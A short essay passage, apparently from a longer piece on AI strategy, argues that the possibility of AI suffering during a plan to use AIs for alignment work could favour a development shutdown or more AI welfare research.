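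The possibility that AIs have value matters more for how people treat them before any takeover. If the AIs working on alignment under Plan A could suffer, the plan might do enormous harm even if it kept humanity safe. A shutdown would avoid creating most of those AIs, so a pessimist who takes their possible suffering seriously has a reason to prefer a shutdown, or to want much more research on AI welfare before Plan A proceeds.
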